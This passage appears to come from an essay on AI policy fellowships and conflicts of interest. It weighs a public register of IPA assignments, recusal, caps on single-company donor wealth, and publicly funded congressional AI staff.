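A public register would be the cheapest reform. Axios' *Scoop*, on the opening of Cruz's inquiry, repeated GAO's warning about gaps in federal data on IPA assignments. A useful register would also cover Congress and list each person's host office, employer, subject and source of pay. Buchanan's entry could have shown both the government's repayments to Georgetown and Open Philanthropy's support for his research centre. Cruz could then have criticised the real connection and would have had less excuse for being unclear about who paid whom. But the register would need to name the original donors, because listing only the manager of a donor-advised fund would make the money look transparent without showing where it came from.

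Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, works best when the decision concerns one company. A fellow who had just left OpenAI could avoid an investigation of OpenAI and still work on the rest of an AI bill. Recusal works badly when a donor has broad interests, because a fellow who avoided everything that might affect Anthropic could do almost no work on AI. Ending the outside tie is better in such cases. Christiano did this before he started his government job. Matheny left the Trust, but only after RAND had advised on the executive order. Think tanks could require their leaders to give up company roles before the organisation advises the government on rules for that company.

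Pooled funding reduces a fellowship's dependence on one donor, and a limit like TechCongress's makes it easier to refuse a donor's demands. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Coefficient Giving's own move from one main donor towards many. But the new donors may not be very independent of one another. If four people who made their money from Anthropic shares each supplied a quarter of a fellowship's budget, the fellowship would meet the 25 percent limit, but its whole budget would depend on the fortunes of one company. Effective altruist groups already lost a major source of funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A better limit would also cap the share of the budget that comes from wealth in any one company or industry.

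Only paying experts with public money would remove the donor altogether. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need such staff partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Congress would have to fund the positions every year, and members would still choose people who suited their politics. Moran wants his new AI specialist to have experience in AI, policy research or national security, so a former Horizon fellow would be an obvious candidate. The job would end that person's dependence on Horizon's donors, but Moran would still have to judge whether the advice was good.
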